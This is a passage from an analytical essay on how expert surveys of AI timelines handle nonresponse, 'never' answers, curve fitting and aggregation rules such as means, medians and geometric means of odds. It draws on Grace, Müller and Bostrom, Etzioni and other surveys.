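A survey refusal is a missing answer to every question, so the same formula applies. Grace and colleagues lost people at these stages in 2023:

| Stage | People |
|---|---|
| Names collected from publications | about 21,800 |
| Email address found | 20,066 |
| Address worked | 18,459 |
| Opened the survey | 3,270 |
| Answered at least one question | 2,778 |
| Reached the end | 2,650 |

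Of the 18,459 researchers contacted, 2,778 (15%) responded. With 85% missing, worst-case assumptions put no bounds on any median. Even the share of researchers who hold a particular opinion is nearly unconstrained. If half of the respondents hold it, the share among everyone contacted could be anywhere from 7.5% to 92.5%. Any conclusion the survey supports about AI researchers in general therefore depends on an assumption about those who did not respond.

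Response rates this low are normal for surveys of AI researchers. Zhang and colleagues got responses from 20% of the people they invited. Grace and colleagues cite a 2022 survey of computational linguists by Michael and colleagues, in which 327 of a target population of 6,323 (5%) took part, and AI Impacts puts the response rate of O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) at 4%. Hamilton (2003) reviewed 199 surveys and found a median rate of 26%, with about 10% expected for surveys sent to more than 20,000 people. A rate of 15% is respectable by that standard, but no rate below 50% gives any bounds.

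Grace and colleagues tried to minimize how much researchers' opinions affected whether they took part. They wrote individually to every author they could find from the six venues, and described the topic only as "the future of AI progress". They announced the survey in advance and sent at least four reminders. In a pilot, they offered $50 to 1,003 researchers and nothing to another 1,003. The paid group had a substantially higher response rate, so they offered everyone $50 for the survey, which took about 16 minutes.

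They then used public information to compare 369 respondents with 589 people who had not responded. Industry researchers were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as people in general, and people in Asia 84% as likely. Most of these characteristics were not significantly related to people's forecasts. The main exception was region, as respondents who had studied in Asia as undergraduates expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the others. They made up about 39% of those who answered that question, and would have made up about 46% if they had responded at the average rate. A rough correction for this moves the forecast earlier by less than a year.

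That correction assumes that, within each region, people who responded think like people who didn't. Critics doubt this. As AI Impacts reports their objections, they argue that researchers worried about AI are keener to take part, that recipients recognise the organisers, and that people who dislike the questions leave. AI Impacts replies to each:

- Respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment, 5%, as the whole group.
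- In 2022, invitations with different combinations of logos all got first response rates of 8% to 9%, although AI Impacts says this was not a careful experiment.
- Only 492 people opened the 2023 survey without answering anything. They could see at most three pages, and only the third mentioned extinction.

The first reply is the strongest, because it shows that enthusiasts probably didn't produce the 5% median. But even without enthusiasts, the sample still lacks the people who ignored the email because they find the subject silly. AI Impacts accepts that AI safety researchers are probably overrepresented and that some people refuse because of their opinions. In 2024 it gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part. Only twelve of the tens of thousands did so, and two of those twelve said they wanted to prevent the consequences they expected from such research.

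How different would the non-respondents have to be to change the result? On a question about the long-run effects of HLMI, 57.8% of respondents gave at least a 5% chance to "extremely bad" outcomes, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). If x is the share among non-respondents, the median over everyone contacted falls below 5% when

15% × 57.8% + 85% × x < 50%

which happens if x is below about 49%. That is only nine points lower than among respondents, and differences of this size exist within the survey. Among respondents who had spent 20 years or more in their field, the share was 48.0%. A weaker claim is much safer. For fewer than a quarter of all those contacted to see at least a 5% chance, the share among non-respondents would have to be below 19%, a third of the rate among respondents.

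AI Impacts suggests paying some people much more than $50 and measuring the effect. Offering this to a random sample of those who had refused could restore the bounds on the median. If 70% of the sample then replied, the share of researchers about whom nothing is known would fall from 85% to about 26%. With the late replies weighted to represent all non-respondents who could be persuaded, the median would lie between the 33rd and 67th percentiles of the answers, apart from sampling error. The median could be bounded only if at least 42% of the sample replied. Müller and Bostrom's follow-up emails had a far lower response rate.

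## How curve fitting and averaging rules treat 0%, 100% and very distant years

If a survey has no "never" option, a forecaster who doubts that an event will ever happen expresses that doubt as a 0% probability or a very distant year. The effect of that answer on the combined forecast depends on how the analyst fits a curve to each person's answers and averages the curves.

The Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which Grace and colleagues ran in 2016, 2022 and 2023, involves both steps. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents a fourth edition, from 2024, but most of the figures below come from the 2023 edition, which Adamczewski reanalysed.

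The series seems never to have had a "never" box for its date questions. AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) prints the questions about individual tasks, which ask only for a number of years or a percentage. AI Impacts has kept the questions almost identical since, and according to Adamczewski, respondents in 2023 typed numbers into text fields.

### Half a million years

Each edition asked about human-level AI in two ways. In this survey, HLMI means that unaided machines can do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers. "Full automation of labour" means that machines could do the same for every *occupation*. The second question drew far more doubt. These are the raw answers from 2023, as Adamczewski reports them:

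| Years until full automation has a probability of | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10 | 40 | 100 | 508,000 |
| 50% | 20 | 70 | 200 | 784,000 |
| 90% | 35 | 100 | 500 | 1,010,000 |

| Probability of full automation within | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 0% | 0% | 10% | 6% |
| 20 years | 0% | 2% | 30% | 12% |
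| 50 years | 0% | 10% | 60% | 25% |

Averaging AI researchers' answers at the 50% level puts full automation 784,000 years away. Nobody can seriously forecast a date that distant, so some respondents must have entered an enormous number to mean "never" or to dismiss the question. The mean doesn't show how many did so. Grace and colleagues put the full-automation questions to 774 people. If half of them got the fixed-probabilities form, their answers at the 50% level add up to about 300 million years. One person entering 300 million would produce that total, and so would thirty people entering ten million each.

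The percentages are better evidence of how common doubt was. At least about 15% of respondents gave full automation a 0% chance within 50 years, and half gave it 10% or less. Some of them may just expect it later, for example in 2150.

The mean answer for HLMI was 1,310 years at the 50% level and 457,000 years at the 90% level. Assuming again that half of the 1,714 respondents got this form, the answers add up to about 1.1 million years at 50% and 390 million at 90%. The people whose answers make up most of the 90% total must therefore have given far smaller numbers at 50%. They look like the experts in Müller and Bostrom's survey who named a year at 50% and ticked "never" at 90%, except that these respondents had to write a very large number instead.

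### The same question asked in two forms

Respondents who got the fixed-years form gave later forecasts in every edition. Grace and colleagues found that in 2023, the combined forecast for HLMI reached 50% after 34 years among people who got the fixed-years form and after 17 years among those who got the fixed-probabilities form. In 2016, the median respondent to the fixed-probabilities form gave HLMI a 50% chance within 40 years, while the median respondent to the fixed-years form gave it a 30% chance.

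For full automation in 2016, the median answers on the fixed-probabilities form were 50, 90 and 200 years for the three probability levels. On the fixed-years form, they were 0%, 0.01% and 3% for 10, 20 and 50 years. The median chance within 50 years was therefore 10% in the half of the sample given the first form and 3% in the other half. The choice between tasks and occupations mattered even more on the fixed-years form, where the median chance within 20 years was 10% for all tasks and 0.01% for all occupations, a thousandfold difference.

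Part of the gap between the two forms could come from sceptics who have to invent a year and choose one that isn't very distant. There must be another reason too, because the same gap appears for events that few people doubt. On the fixed-years form, the median respondent in 2023 gave retail sales work a 50% chance of being automatable by 2043, according to Adamczewski, and more than a quarter of respondents gave it 100% by 2073. On the other form, about 85% of respondents put their 50% date in 2043 or earlier.

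Published forecasts from the survey combine both forms, so every headline date mixes sceptics who wrote 0% with sceptics who made up a year.

### A curve that has to reach 100%

Three percentages and three dates can't be averaged together, so analysts turn each person's three answers into a full curve F(t) before combining them. Curves also let them compare editions of the survey, because "within 20 years" meant 2036 in the first and 2043 in the third. Adamczewski thinks it may be better to use the raw answers if an analyst needs only one form of one question from one year.

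Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a standard family of curves for waiting times. It has a shape k and a scale θ:

F(t) = [1 / (Γ(k) × θ^k)] × ∫ x^(k−1) × e^(−x/θ) dx, with x running from 0 to t

Here Γ(k) is a constant that makes the total probability 100%. The fitting program looks for the k and θ that minimize the sum of the squared gaps between the expert's three probabilities and the curve. For any k and θ, F(t) approaches 100% as t increases, so no gamma curve can represent an expert who thinks the event may never happen.

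Suppose an expert gives full automation a 30% chance of ever becoming feasible, and answers 10%, 14% and 22% for the next 10, 20 and 50 years. A gamma curve with k = 0.5 and θ = 1,280 years passes within a tenth of a percentage point of all three answers. Here is what the expert thinks and what the curve gives:

| Years from now | 10 | 20 | 50 | 100 | 200 | 500 | 1,000 | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
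| Expert's own view | 10% | 14% | 22% | 27% | 29% | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Fitted gamma curve | 10% | 14% | 22% | 31% | 42% | 62% | 79% | 100% |

The fitted curve reaches 50% after about 290 years and 90% after about 1,700. The expert would have answered "never" if asked for either date. The fit has turned "probably never" into a forecast that the event is certain but late. No check of the fit against the expert's answers would reveal this, because the survey asked only about the first three columns. The same problem arises in medical studies when patients are still well at the end.

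If an expert enters 0% for all three years, no gamma curve fits best. Every gamma curve gives some probability to the next ten years, and moving the curve later always brings it closer to the three zeros. Unless the analyst adds a rule for such cases, the fitted date depends on when the software stops searching.

If every individual curve reaches 100%, their average does too, so the published forecast gives "never" a probability of zero whatever the respondents believe. Even if everyone on a panel thought full automation was unlikely ever to happen, the forecast would still include a date for an 80% or 90% chance of it.

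### Why better curves changed so little

A gamma curve can match two points exactly but usually not three. Adamczewski found that the curve often matches two of a respondent's answers well and almost ignores the third, which in those cases is always the one at 10% or 90%. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%, which cut the chance of "later or never" from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

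Squared error is partly to blame, because it treats the step from 90% to 99.98% like any other ten-point error. Adamczewski tried a different measure, the log loss, which penalises an error more heavily when it turns a real doubt into near-certainty:

log loss = −Σ [p × log(q) + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

where p is the expert's probability and q the curve's. This removed the worst misfits. Adamczewski also replaced the gamma with flexible curves that pass through all three answers exactly, and tried other standard families such as the Weibull. None of these changes had much effect on the combined forecast.

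Adamczewski does not fully understand why, but suggests that most of the gamma fits were acceptable to begin with. This is plausible because a minority of bad fits has little effect on the average. If 15% of the curves are ten percentage points too high in some year and the rest are right, the mean probability for that year is only 1.5 points too high. If some of the bad curves are too low instead, the error is smaller. The median may not change at all, since it depends only on the middle curves.

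Another likely, less comforting reason is that the alternatives in the reanalysis all seem to reach 100%, as the gamma does, and this is the property that matters most for "never". The flexible curves can have an earliest and a latest possible year, but they still reach 100% because they are probability distributions over years. The reanalysis shows that the shape of such curves hardly matters, but it doesn't test what would happen if a sceptic's curve could level off at 30%.

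Judging by the table for the invented expert, a curve that levels off can't differ much from a gamma curve in the first 50 years, because it still has to pass near the same three answers. The 50% date for HLMI, which was 2047 in the 2023 survey, would therefore probably change little. But dates several centuries away depend almost entirely on how the curves continue after the last answer.

### Mean and median for full automation

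Grace and colleagues average the fitted curves with the mean of probabilities, while Adamczewski's preferred version uses the median. Adamczewski gives these dates for the 2023 survey:

| Question | Curve | Rule | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI (all tasks) | gamma | mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Full automation (all occupations) | gamma | mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions combined | flexible | median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

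(Grace and colleagues published 2116 where this table has 2110.)

The year 2843 is the clearest sign of "never" in the survey. The mean of probabilities can't reach 80% if more than a fifth of the experts give the event a 0% chance however far ahead they look. Every fitted curve eventually rises above zero, so the mean does reach 80%, but only after eight centuries, when enough of the sceptics' curves have risen. The year indicates that a sizeable minority doubts the event will ever happen, and it has no meaning as a forecast.

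It is tempting to compare 2843 with 2103 and conclude that the median removes 740 years of doubt. But the last row also combines the two questions, and HLMI alone reaches 80% by 2110 even with the mean. Adamczewski gave the two questions equal weight by resampling the smaller set of answers, so a reader can work out what the mean would have been for the combined data in 2110:

(80% + 50%) / 2 = 65%

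With the median, the combined forecast had reached 80% seven years earlier. The averaging rule therefore accounts for at least 15 percentage points of the difference at that date, apart from the small effect of the different curves. The mean for the combined data would reach 80% between 2110 and 2843, but the published dates don't show exactly when.

The effect also appears for full automation alone, when all the fitted curves are gamma curves. Adamczewski reports that for 2040 and 2060, most experts give very low probabilities and a few give high ones, which pulls the mean well above the median. For 2080 and 2100, one large group is near zero and another is near 100%. A majority are almost certain that full automation will have become feasible by 2500, so the median for that year is close to 100%, but the mean is still below 80%.

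The early part of this pattern is visible in the raw answers above, without any curve fitting. The mean chance of full automation within 50 years is 25%, and the median is 10%. The median is lower because it reflects the larger group, and at this stage the optimists are the smaller one.

Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that the median is an improvement and chose it mainly for a mathematical convenience described below. The reanalysis also shows the middle half of the experts' curves as a shaded band, which recovers part of what the median hides. In the combined data, a quarter of the experts give less than a 1% chance by 2048, and a quarter still give less than 25% by 2103. The second figure is a better measure of doubt than the 80% date under either rule. Earlier plots instead showed a 95% confidence interval for the mean, which is narrow in a large survey however much the experts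 disagree.

### Is it right to combine the two questions?

Full automation has had a later 50% date than HLMI in every edition for which both dates are available:

| Survey | HLMI | Full automation |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 |

Experts gave later dates for full automation than for HLMI, which is odd, since machines that can do every task should be able to do every job. The best argument for combining the two questions is that the later forecast tends to go unreported when they stay separate. Adamczewski checked 20 articles that cite the 2023 survey and found seven that reported either date. Six gave only the date for HLMI and one gave both, so the more sceptical forecast was mostly left out without any statistical treatment. AI Impacts called its own headline forecast biased for leaving out full automation in *What do ML researchers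 think about AI in 2022?* (2022), its preliminary report on the previous edition of the survey.

As Grace and colleagues point out, only the HLMI question included the instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. A researcher who expects a war to end AI development should therefore ignore the war when answering that question but count it when answering the full-automation question, where it could justify "never". The full-automation question also came after questions about particular jobs, including one that respondents had to pick as among the last that could be automated. Thinking about the hardest job first probably makes people more cautious, and perhaps more realistic. A date that combines answers to both questions averages over these differences, so nobody can say exactly what assumptions it reflects.

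### Why the median is the same in both directions

Adamczewski chose medians because, conveniently, medians over probabilities and medians over years give the same curve. Adamczewski thought this was probably a theorem but had not written a proof and asked readers for one. With an odd number of experts, the earlier argument about a 50% chance by 2050 works for any probability p and any year t, because an expert gives a probability of at least p by year t exactly when that expert's date for p is t or earlier.

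The proof also covers experts who answer "never". Their infinite date is later than every t, and their probability curve is below p at every t, so they fall on the same side whether dates are compared with t or probabilities with p. If more than half of the experts have infinite dates, the median date is "never" and the median probability is below p at every t.

With an even number of experts there are two middle values, and averaging them, as analysts usually do, can make the median probability disagree with the median date. Suppose A gives a 50% chance by 2040 and 90% by 2050, while B gives 20% by 2050 and never reaches 50%. Averaging their probabilities for 2050 gives 55%, so the median passes 50% by then. Averaging their 50% dates, 2040 and infinity, gives "never". The two medians agree if the analyst instead picks one middle value, pairing the later date with the lower probability or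 the earlier date with the higher one. In a survey of several hundred people, this rarely matters unless close to half of them give forecasts that never reach the probability in question.

### One zero can decide everything

Some forecasting researchers recommend a third rule, the geometric mean of odds. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, so 80% means odds of 4. The rule multiplies the experts' odds and takes the nth root:

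combined odds = (o₁ × o₂ × … × oₙ)^(1/n), where oᵢ = pᵢ / (1 − pᵢ)

and then converts the result back into a probability. Its attraction is that it responds to very small probabilities. In Adamczewski's example, one expert gives 10% and another gives 1%. If the second expert changes to 0.1%, the ordinary mean barely moves, from 5.5% to 5.05%, although that expert now thinks the event ten times less likely. The geometric mean of odds falls from 3.2% to 1.0%.

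The same property makes this rule fail when an answer is exactly 0% or 100%. An answer of 0% has odds of zero, so the product is zero and the combined forecast is 0%, even if 99 other experts said 90%. A single 100% has infinite odds and forces the result to 100%. If the panel contains one of each, the result is undefined. In the 2023 data, the rule fails for nearly every year because many of the fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%.

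Software rounding also distorts extreme forecasts. Computers store numbers very close to zero more precisely than numbers very close to one, so they can store a probability of one in a billion billion but round one minus that amount to exactly 1. As a result, very confident forecasts that an event will happen become certainties sooner than equally confident forecasts that it won't. More careful programming could fix this, but exact 0% and 100% answers would remain because many respondents typed them themselves.

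The way round this is to cap extreme answers, which statisticians call winsorising. The analyst picks a limit such as 1%, raises everything below it to 1%, and lowers everything above 99% to 99%. The result then depends heavily on the limit. Suppose nine experts say 50% and one says 0%:

| Lowest probability allowed | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|
| 10% | 45% |
| 1% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 33% |
| 0.0001% | 20% |
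| no limit | 0% |

The answers give no reason to prefer one row over another. An expert who wrote 0% may have meant "under 1%" or "impossible", and a sensible limit would depend on which. For this reason Adamczewski rejects capping for a headline result, but uses it to study the ordinary mean of probabilities. For both HLMI and full automation, the ordinary mean gave roughly the same curve as the geometric mean of odds with limits of about 10% and 90%. In the invented panel, the ordinary mean is also 45%, the same as in the first row. By this comparison, averaging probabilities amounts to distrusting every answer below 10% or above 90%, which is strange in a survey whose fixed-probabilities form asks for dates at those two levels.

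Capping also changes what a "never" means. With a limit of 1%, the calculation treats an expert who thinks full automation is impossible as giving it a 1% chance of becoming feasible next year, and the same 1% chance by the year 3000.

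## Effect on forecasts of AI capabilities

Müller and Bostrom left "never" answers out of their medians but reported how many respondents chose "never" at each probability level. The table below adds these answers back using the formula for the shift in the median. It counts "never" as infinity and assumes that all 170 respondents answered at every level.

| | 10% chance of HLMI | 50% chance | 90% chance |
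|---|---|---|---|
| People who ticked "never" | 2 | 7 | 28 |
| Published median | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |
| Quantile of the dated answers that becomes the median | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| Estimated median with "never" included | 2022 | 2042 | 2101 |

The 50% median hardly changes, because seven "never" answers move it only three or four places along the ordered list of dates. The 28 "never" answers at the 90% level move the 90% median 14 places, or about 26 years.

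The last row is an estimate, because the paper shows the distribution of dates in a chart but doesn't list them. At the 90% level, the dated answers have a median of 2075 and a mean of 2183, which are 62 and 170 years after 2013. In a lognormal distribution with that median and mean, 60% of the dates fall by 2101. Its standard deviation is about 430 years, fairly close to the published 396, so its shape seems about right. People tend to choose round years, so the true median could easily be 2100. If 20 people had left the 90% question blank, the 28 "never" answers would be a larger share of the total and the estimate would be 2107.

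The mean is much more sensitive to how "never" answers are handled. Counting the 28 "never" answers as the year 5000, the latest on the questionnaire's menu, would move the mean 90% date from 2183 to 2647.

### Who is 90% sure?

Müller and Bostrom conclude that AI will "very likely (with 90% probability)" reach overall human ability by 2075. But only people who are at least 90% sure that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will ever exist can name a year by which it has a 90% chance of existing. If everyone else is left out, the result reflects only the respondents most confident that HLMI will exist.

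21 people gave a year at 50% and "never" at 90%, assuming that nobody ticked "never" at one level and gave a year at a higher one. Their answers count towards the 50% median (2040) but not the 90% median (2075), so a line drawn through the three medians doesn't show the forecast of a single group of people.

With the same assumption, the counts put limits on the average probability that HLMI never exists:

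| Answers | People | Probability of "never" |
|---|---|---|
| "Never" at all three levels | 2 | 90% to 100% |
| "Never" at 50% and 90% | 5 | 50% to 90% |
| "Never" at 90% only | 21 | 10% to 50% |
| A year at every level | 142 | 0% to 10% |
| Average over everyone | 170 | 4% to 18% |

The lower limit is (2 × 90% + 5 × 50% + 21 × 10%) / 170 = 3.8%, and the same sum with the upper figures gives an upper limit of 18.4%. More than half of the gap comes from the 142 people who never ticked the box, since each could still have a doubt of up to 10%.

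The mean of probabilities therefore levels off between 82% and 96%, so it may never reach 90%. If everyone's probability of "never" is at the midpoint of its range, the average is 11% and the combined forecast levels off at 89%. Averaging probabilities would then give "never" as the panel's 90% date, whereas the published median is 2075.

The next question on the form avoided the problem by asking people to assume that HLMI would exist and to give the probability that machines would greatly surpass every human in most professions within 30 years of its arrival. The mean answer was 62% and the median 75%, with group medians ranging from 50% among the most-cited AI authors to 90% among people from the AGI conferences. Multiplying by the chance of HLMI gives the probability that HLMI arrives and machines then surpass humans in this way. If doubts about the two steps are unrelated, this lowers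 the mean from 62% to between 51% and 60%.

Later summaries seldom mention the missing answers. AI Impacts' *Müller and Bostrom AI Progress Poll* gives the medians without mentioning them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field, cites the survey for a roughly 50% probability of HLMI by mid-century. The "never" answers hardly affect that figure, so it can be cited without them.

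Comparing surveys' 90% dates is riskier than comparing their 50% dates. In the surveys listed in AI Impacts' *AI Timeline Surveys* (2015, since updated), the 50% medians run from 2035 to 2074, while experts' 90% dates run from 2065 to 2288. The surveys asked different people, used different definitions and treated sceptics differently. Müller and Bostrom excluded sceptics at the 90% level. The two latest dates, 2186 and 2288, come from AI Impacts' own surveys, which average sceptics' fitted curves with everyone else's.

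### Polls that offer a few categories

In the AI@50 poll of 2006, the median answer on simulating human intelligence was the same with or without the "never" votes. Müller and Bostrom also print two questions from the same day about understanding the human brain well enough to simulate thought. There, "never" was less common but leaving it out changes the median category:

| Earliest date for | Votes | "Never" | Median, all votes | Median without "never" |
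|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulating every aspect of human intelligence | 123 | 41% | more than 50 years | more than 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's basic operations | 89 | 21% | 100 years or more | within 50 years |
| Understanding the brain's architecture | 110 | 14% | more than 50 years | 26 to 50 years |

The share of "never" answers matters less here than how close the median is to the edge of a category. On the second question, 44 of the 89 voters chose 50 years or less, so the median vote was the first one in the next category. If one more of the 89 had done so, the median would have been 50 years or less. If all 123 people who voted on the first question were still in the room, 34 of them did not vote on the second, far more than enough to put the median on either side of 50 years.

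Analysts can also merge "never" with the latest dated category. In 2016 Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, asked Fellows of the AAAI, a professional association for AI researchers, when superintelligence would arrive. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* records 80 replies, a response rate of 41%:

| | All replies | Without "never" |
|---|---|---|
| Within 10 years | 0% | 0% |
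| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% | 10% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% | 90% |
| Never | 25% | – |

Etzioni added the last two groups together. BioEdge then reported the result as showing that 92% of experts thought superintelligence was "beyond the foreseeable horizon". Merging the groups is correct for a claim about the next 25 years, since neither expects superintelligence by then. But merging them hides that 75% of the Fellows expected superintelligence eventually. One of them wrote, "Centuries most likely. But not never."

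Etzioni had used the poll to argue that experts do not see superintelligence as a threat. Allan Dafoe and the AI researcher Stuart Russell objected in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* (MIT Technology Review). The poll contained no question about threats, and Russell, who does worry about the threat, had himself answered "more than 25 years". Dafoe and Russell also pointed out that the result was unsurprising, because more than half of Müller and Bostrom's respondents had given a date more than 25 years away for even a 50% chance of HLMI.

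Their reply deals well with the 67.5%, but it doesn't explain the 25% who said "never". That share looks high compared with the 4% who ticked "never" at the 50% level for HLMI, but superintelligence is a more demanding event, and Etzioni's question didn't specify a probability. A Fellow who thought superintelligence was 40% likely and one who thought it was impossible could both have chosen "never".

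### Missing answers in an old poll and a book of interviews

Readers can also mistake a printing error for missing answers. The AI researcher Donald Michie reported a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists about when a computing system would show intelligence at adult human level. Müller and Bostrom reprint the results from Michie's graph as percentages, but these add up to only 62. *Self-assessment in expert AI predictions* gives almost the same figures as numbers of people:

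| | 5 years | 10 years | 20 years | 50 years | More than 50 years | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Percentages" as reprinted | 0 | 1 | 17 | 19 | 25 | 62 |
| Number of experts | 0 | 1 | 16 | 20 | 26 | 63 |
| Experts as a share of 63 | 0% | 2% | 25% | 32% | 41% | 100% |

The "percentages" are almost certainly head counts, which differ slightly because people read the graph differently. AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* also counts 63 respondents to this question. The head counts also fit AI Impacts' *Michie Survey*, which describes the experts as split roughly evenly between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years.

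Taken literally, the reprinted figures leave 38% of people unaccounted for. If those people had said "never", the median would be "more than 50 years". The true median is 50 years, whichever answer one assigns to the four people who did not respond. The poll had no "never" option, so sceptics presumably chose "more than 50 years".

For *Architects of Intelligence* (2018), Martin Ford interviewed 23 prominent people in AI and asked them for the year by which human-level AI would be at least 50% likely. Eighteen gave a year, 16 of them anonymously, and five gave none. The 18 dates run from 2029 to 2200, with a mean of 2099 and a median of 2093.

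The median of the 23 would be 2068 if the five had all given very early dates, and 2118 if they had all said "never". Ford's headline figure was the mean, which has no such limits.

### How the newest surveys ask

Some recent surveys avoid the problem by not asking for a date. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a panel of 339 experts whom the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed about once a month since June 2025. In the numerical questions, experts give the probability of an event by a fixed date, percentiles of a quantity such as a benchmark score, or a single estimate. None of the questions from the first three surveys has a "never" box. A sceptic can enter 0% or a low score, which counts towards the median like any other answer.

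The institute's 2026 questions on artificial general intelligence do ask for a year, but separately from whether it will arrive.

Murphy and colleagues also publish their rules for unusable answers:

- If a person's percentiles are out of order, they delete that person's forecast for the question.
- They move impossible values to the nearest possible one. For example, nobody could forecast a lower best score on the FrontierMath benchmark than the 19% that AI had already achieved.
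- They removed two experts who both rushed through the surveys and wrote almost nothing to explain their forecasts.

The first two rules and a cap on extreme job forecasts changed or removed less than 1% of forecasts, so these choices can't have moved the medians much.

Several members of this panel waive questions on which they have inside information, so a blank can mean that a member knows more than the others, unlike a "don't know". These forecasts are unlikely to be missing at random, since an employee who has seen an unreleased model do well would probably have given a higher forecast than members who work elsewhere. Murphy and colleagues don't say how many forecasts the panel loses this way. Other members have a reason to answer every question, because their chance of winning a prize for accuracy depends on the share of questions they answer.

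Refusals leave a much larger gap. The institute recruited its four groups of experts partly from lists of 4,013 people, of whom 280 (7%) had completed at least one survey. That is too few to put any worst-case bounds on the median forecast of everyone on the lists.

Murphy and colleagues instead weight the answers to match the people they first set out to recruit. People with ties to effective altruism, a movement in which concern about AI is common, made up 28% of respondents but 14% of that target group. Employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, at 8% of respondents and 18% of the target group. Weighting barely changed the results, which suggests that these two imbalances had little effect, but it can't correct for differences within each group between people who responded and people who didn't.

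Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the gamma curves in their 2019 survey assigned no probability to "never", and they suspect this is partly why their combined forecast was so steep. Murphy and colleagues also fit gamma curves, but to quantities such as investment rather than arrival dates, so the same objection doesn't apply.

### A milestone that has been reached

No survey can yet show whether the "never" answers about HLMI were right. But in 2025 the institute's panel also estimated the probability that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, and this has since happened. These are seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. One had already been solved without AI.

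| Experts' probabilities | By end of 2027 | By end of 2030 | By end of 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower quartile | 3% | 10% | 30% |
| Median | 10% | 20% | 60% |
| Upper quartile | 20% | 50% | 81% |
| 90th percentile | 45% | 65% | 95% |

On 20 November 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he had used the company's AI model Claude to find a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Williams (2026) reports in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the proof consists of 17 million lines of computer-checkable code, and that independent mathematicians confirmed it with several checking programs the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, another of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. Both results came more than a year before the earliest date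 in the question.

A low forecast can reflect many different doubts. A mathematician on the panel wrote that current AI did not seem capable of such creative work. Other experts expected that AI would need an entirely new design first, or saw little money in solving such problems. Many pointed out that the Clay Institute waits at least two years after publication before it awards a prize. One expert put "60% as some hard limit" on whether any of the conjectures could be solved, which implies a probability of at least 40% for "never".

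The doubt about prize rules came partly from misreading the question, which doesn't require an award. It requires a credible report from the Clay Institute that someone has found a solution, and a majority of five mathematicians must agree that the AI's part was original and important, and that the solution was probably impossible without it. If no such report appears in time, the official answer is "no", so an expert's "no" could count as correct even if they were wrong about the mathematics.

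On the prediction site Metaculus, *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) sets a stricter test, requiring an AI system to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal. In one snapshot, its 17 forecasters had a median of December 2035 and gave a 7.3% chance to "after January 2070", which also covers "never". The Riemann proof may not meet this test, because Alpöge guided the search (MoveTheNeedle.news, *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks*, 2026) and an attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages (Romero, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*, 2026).

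Suppose the panellists had instead given the year in which they thought the chance would reach 50%, and the least confident quarter had answered "never". Drawing straight lines between the published figures gives a median of about 2038 with the "never" answers included and about 2035 without them. Leaving them out would have brought the forecast about three years closer to the actual date, but only because the event came early; it would have made the forecast worse if the event had come in 2060.

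If the 2027 question resolves as "yes", a forecast of 10% would get a Brier score of 0.81 and a forecast of 0% would get 1.00, where lower is better. An uninformed forecast of 50% would get 0.25, better than at least nine in ten of the experts. This single result would not show that a 10% forecast was wrong, because events with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten.

Checking only milestones that have been reached is also unfair to sceptics. An event can prove a "never" wrong, but no amount of waiting can prove it right, so a list of achievements includes only the "never" answers that were wrong. It also omits optimists' mistakes, such as the forecasts of seventeen experts in Michie's poll who expected human-level AI by 1992. The people who answered "never" to RAND's 1964 question about a military force on the Moon have been right so far.

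## Effect on forecasts of conscious AI

When Müller and Bostrom asked for the year by which human-level AI would be 50% likely, 4% of their respondents answered "never". People are much more doubtful about conscious AI, because many think no machine could have experiences, however capable it became. *Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (2026) surveyed members of the public and practitioners in the field, and about half of all respondents strongly rejected the claim that AI models are, or will become, capable of thought and consciousness.

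When doubt is that common, a median that includes the "never" answers may have no date at all.

### A 90% date from people who doubt the event

In May 2024, Dreksler and colleagues surveyed 582 AI researchers and 825 US adults about AI systems with subjective experience, meaning they perceive or feel things from their own point of view. Some respondents got fixed-years questions and the rest got fixed-probabilities questions, which had no "never" option. Everyone was then asked for the probability that such a system will never exist.

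| | AI researchers | US public |
|---|---|---|
| Probability by 2034, median (mean) | 25% (34%) | 30% (36%) |
| Probability by 2100, median (mean) | 70% (61%) | 60% (58%) |
| Median year for a 10% chance | 2030 | 2030 |
| Median year for a 50% chance | 2050 | 2050 |
| Median year for a 90% chance | 2100 | 2075 |
| Probability of "never", median (mean) | 10% (29%) | 25% (37%) |

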